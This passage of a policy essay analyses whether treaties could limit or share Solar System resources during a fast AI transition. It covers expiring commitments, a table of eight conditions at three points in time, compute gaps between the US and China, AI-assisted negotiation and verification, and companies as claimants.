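To guard against such mistakes, Forethought recommends commitments that expire unless governments renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

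An expiry date could be dangerous in a fast AI transition, though, because it might fall after one country had pulled ahead. That country could then end the rules by declining to renew them, much as members of the Antarctic fishing commission let the rule spreading out the krill catch lapse in 2024. The ban on Antarctic mining, by contrast, continues until governments agree to change it. Such a rule can still include a review date, so that governments can correct mistakes without giving the leading country an easy way to end the rule.

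Another response is to wait and ask a more capable AI. If the AI is trustworthy, it could presumably design better rules than today's diplomats, and if it isn't, people will have more serious problems than space law. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some opportunities will close before the AI can give its advice. By then, the winner may be known and have no reason to follow it. They also point out that treaties take years for reasons that greater intelligence doesn't remove, such as the time people need to learn a subject and the schedules of institutions.

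Current systems are also better at tasks a computer can check than at judgement. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that pattern lasts, AI could learn to build a mine in space before it could give good advice on who should own one. A temporary ban would suit both those who want to wait and those who want to act, because it would keep the question of ownership open until the advice improves.

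### The eight conditions over time

The eight conditions that might explain earlier agreements can be scored for an agreement to limit or share the resources of the Solar System, at three points in time. "Now" is December 2026. "Midway" is when automated industry has begun to work in space but at least two countries could still come out ahead. The third point is when everyone can see which country or company will be able to outbuild all the others.

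| | Now | Midway | Once a leader is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain winners** | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Low value** | Partly | No | No |
| **Capable parties inside** | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Access preferred** | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Claims spared** | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Checkable compliance** | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **No ready industry** | Yes | No | No |
| **Enough time** | Partly | No | No |

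Who would win is already less uncertain than it was with the Moon in 1967. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and projects that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. Two data centres may not be representative, but the gap between the chip industries is similar. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly 4 percent of Nvidia's.

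The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. At today's pace, a country nine months behind is still a serious competitor. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a nine-month lag would equal seven and a half years of progress at today's pace, which could be enough to settle the outcome.

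Space resources have little value yet, because nobody makes money from mining in space. Forethought thinks officials regard very rapid expansion into space within the next 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely. But a few investors are already paying companies to prepare for asteroid mining, so this condition only partly holds. The officials' disbelief makes concessions easier, since a government gives up little by renouncing what it never expects to have, but it also removes the reason to negotiate at all. In 1958 governments could see the Soviet Union building bases in Antarctica, and nothing comparable worries them about the asteroids.

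All the main space powers are now parties to the Outer Space Treaty and sit on the UN's space committee. Midway through the transition, one of them could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, or let a company act for it. Once one power is clearly ahead, only its membership will matter much, and it will remain a member only if it wants to.

The United States wants open access to space but also wants its companies to own what they extract, as it does for the seabed. While it is unclear who will lead in space, each power has reason to keep access open, because a rival could pull ahead and shut it out. A power with a clear lead no longer has that reason, because no rival could exclude it.

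No country would have to give up a territorial claim to join a space treaty today. Midway through a fast AI transition, companies would have mines and safety zones that they regarded as theirs, and their governments would hesitate to take them away. A country that had taken the lead would have to hand back most of what it was using.

Other governments can watch launches now, but they cannot easily tell what a distant machine is for. A company could describe its solar collectors as a power supply for its mine, and for the first few years that would be true. Compliance becomes easy to check once industry in space is enormous, but by then proof of a violation would do the other governments little good.

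No company has the equipment to seize a large part of the Solar System this year. Midway through the transition, by definition, someone does. If negotiations began now, whether a treaty came in time would depend mainly on how long they took. Seven months would very probably be soon enough, but nineteen years might not be. If they began midway, even seven months could be too long if the number of machines in space was doubling every month.

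If space follows the pattern of the earlier cases, a ban on large resource grabs is possible now but would soon become unrealistic. Midway through the transition, governments might still agree on how to divide the resources. After that, the rest of the world would depend on the leader's generosity.

### What AI could add to a treaty

AI could speed up the drafting of a treaty, but drafting is seldom the slowest part. If preparing and translating texts took 4 of the 18 months before the Antarctic Treaty was signed, doing that work instantly would have brought the signing forward by only 4 months. Persuading governments took the rest of the time, and their parliaments then had to ratify the treaty.

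AI negotiators might help more with mutual overconfidence, which lasts partly because neither side wants to reveal its real strength. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could fully brief an AI delegate. The delegates would share what they knew with each other, report only the agreement and forget everything else. This could bring the two sides' estimates of their relative strength closer, but only if each government believed that the delegates really forgot and that its rival had briefed its own delegate honestly. A government could still gain by exaggerating its strength to its delegate.

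Verification has already improved. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's site could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, without needing permission to visit. With AI to read the images, a small research group could probably monitor most of the world's launch sites and large factories. Forethought distinguishes software, where laws to slow progress would be hard to enforce, from industry, where changes are visible and take longer. An agreement limiting how much machinery each country launched would therefore be easier to police than one limiting the machinery's intelligence.

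The most ambitious idea is to have machines enforce the treaty. Two countries might build automated armed forces that could not violate an agreement, or give a third-party "treaty bot" the power to enforce it. If that worked, a winner could not break its promise, which would answer the main objection to sharing agreements.

However, each side would need to be sure of the other's software, and nobody currently knows how to guarantee what an advanced AI will do. A treaty bot also raises the same questions as Leopold's international association, above all who controls it and who can switch it off. A bot that one company trained and could update would be neutral only in name. An agreement that nobody can break would also bind the parties even if they all came to regret it, so ignorance when signing would do much more harm. The countries would also have to install any such system before it was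 clear who would lead, for the same reason they would have to sign the treaty by then.

### When the claimant is a company

The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies, so a government can refuse a licence to a company it wants to stop. Companies are in some ways easier to restrain than states, because they need launch sites, chips, staff and customers on Earth, and their home government can tax them or take them over.

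The home government may not want to stop a company from claiming territory in space. SpaceX owns both the Colossus 2 AI data center and the rockets that brought down the cost of launch, so an American company already has two of the main things a land grab in space would need. If it took most of the asteroids, the United States would gain a large advantage over China. Washington might then defend the company's mines as lawful "use" of space, and other governments would be in the same position as they are over American seabed permits.

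A company can also look for a more helpful government, as The Metals Company did when it applied to the United States. 80,000 Hours estimates the private space industry at just over $300 billion, against about $70 billion in government space budgets, so a small country such as Luxembourg could gain a lot from hosting one large company.

Companies may also be worse partners for a sharing agreement. A company that can sell everything it produces at a steady price has less reason than a government to prefer a guaranteed share to gambling on a larger one. The same is true of its shareholders if they hold many other investments.

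Competition between companies creates some uncertainty about who will win, but this does more to encourage national laws than treaties. If five American companies might each come to dominate space, all five could support a domestic limit on how much any one of them may take, because each would otherwise risk getting nothing. Most American politicians would also prefer that no single company became more powerful than the government. China would gain little from such a law, since it would still expect an American company to win.

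The closest precedent for a private body taking territory is Leopold's association, which governments recognised because each preferred it to a strong rival. Governments could tolerate a company's control of the asteroids for the same reason, if the alternative seemed to be control by another great power. They would be relying on the company to stay weak, but it would soon grow strong if its machines doubled in number twice a year.
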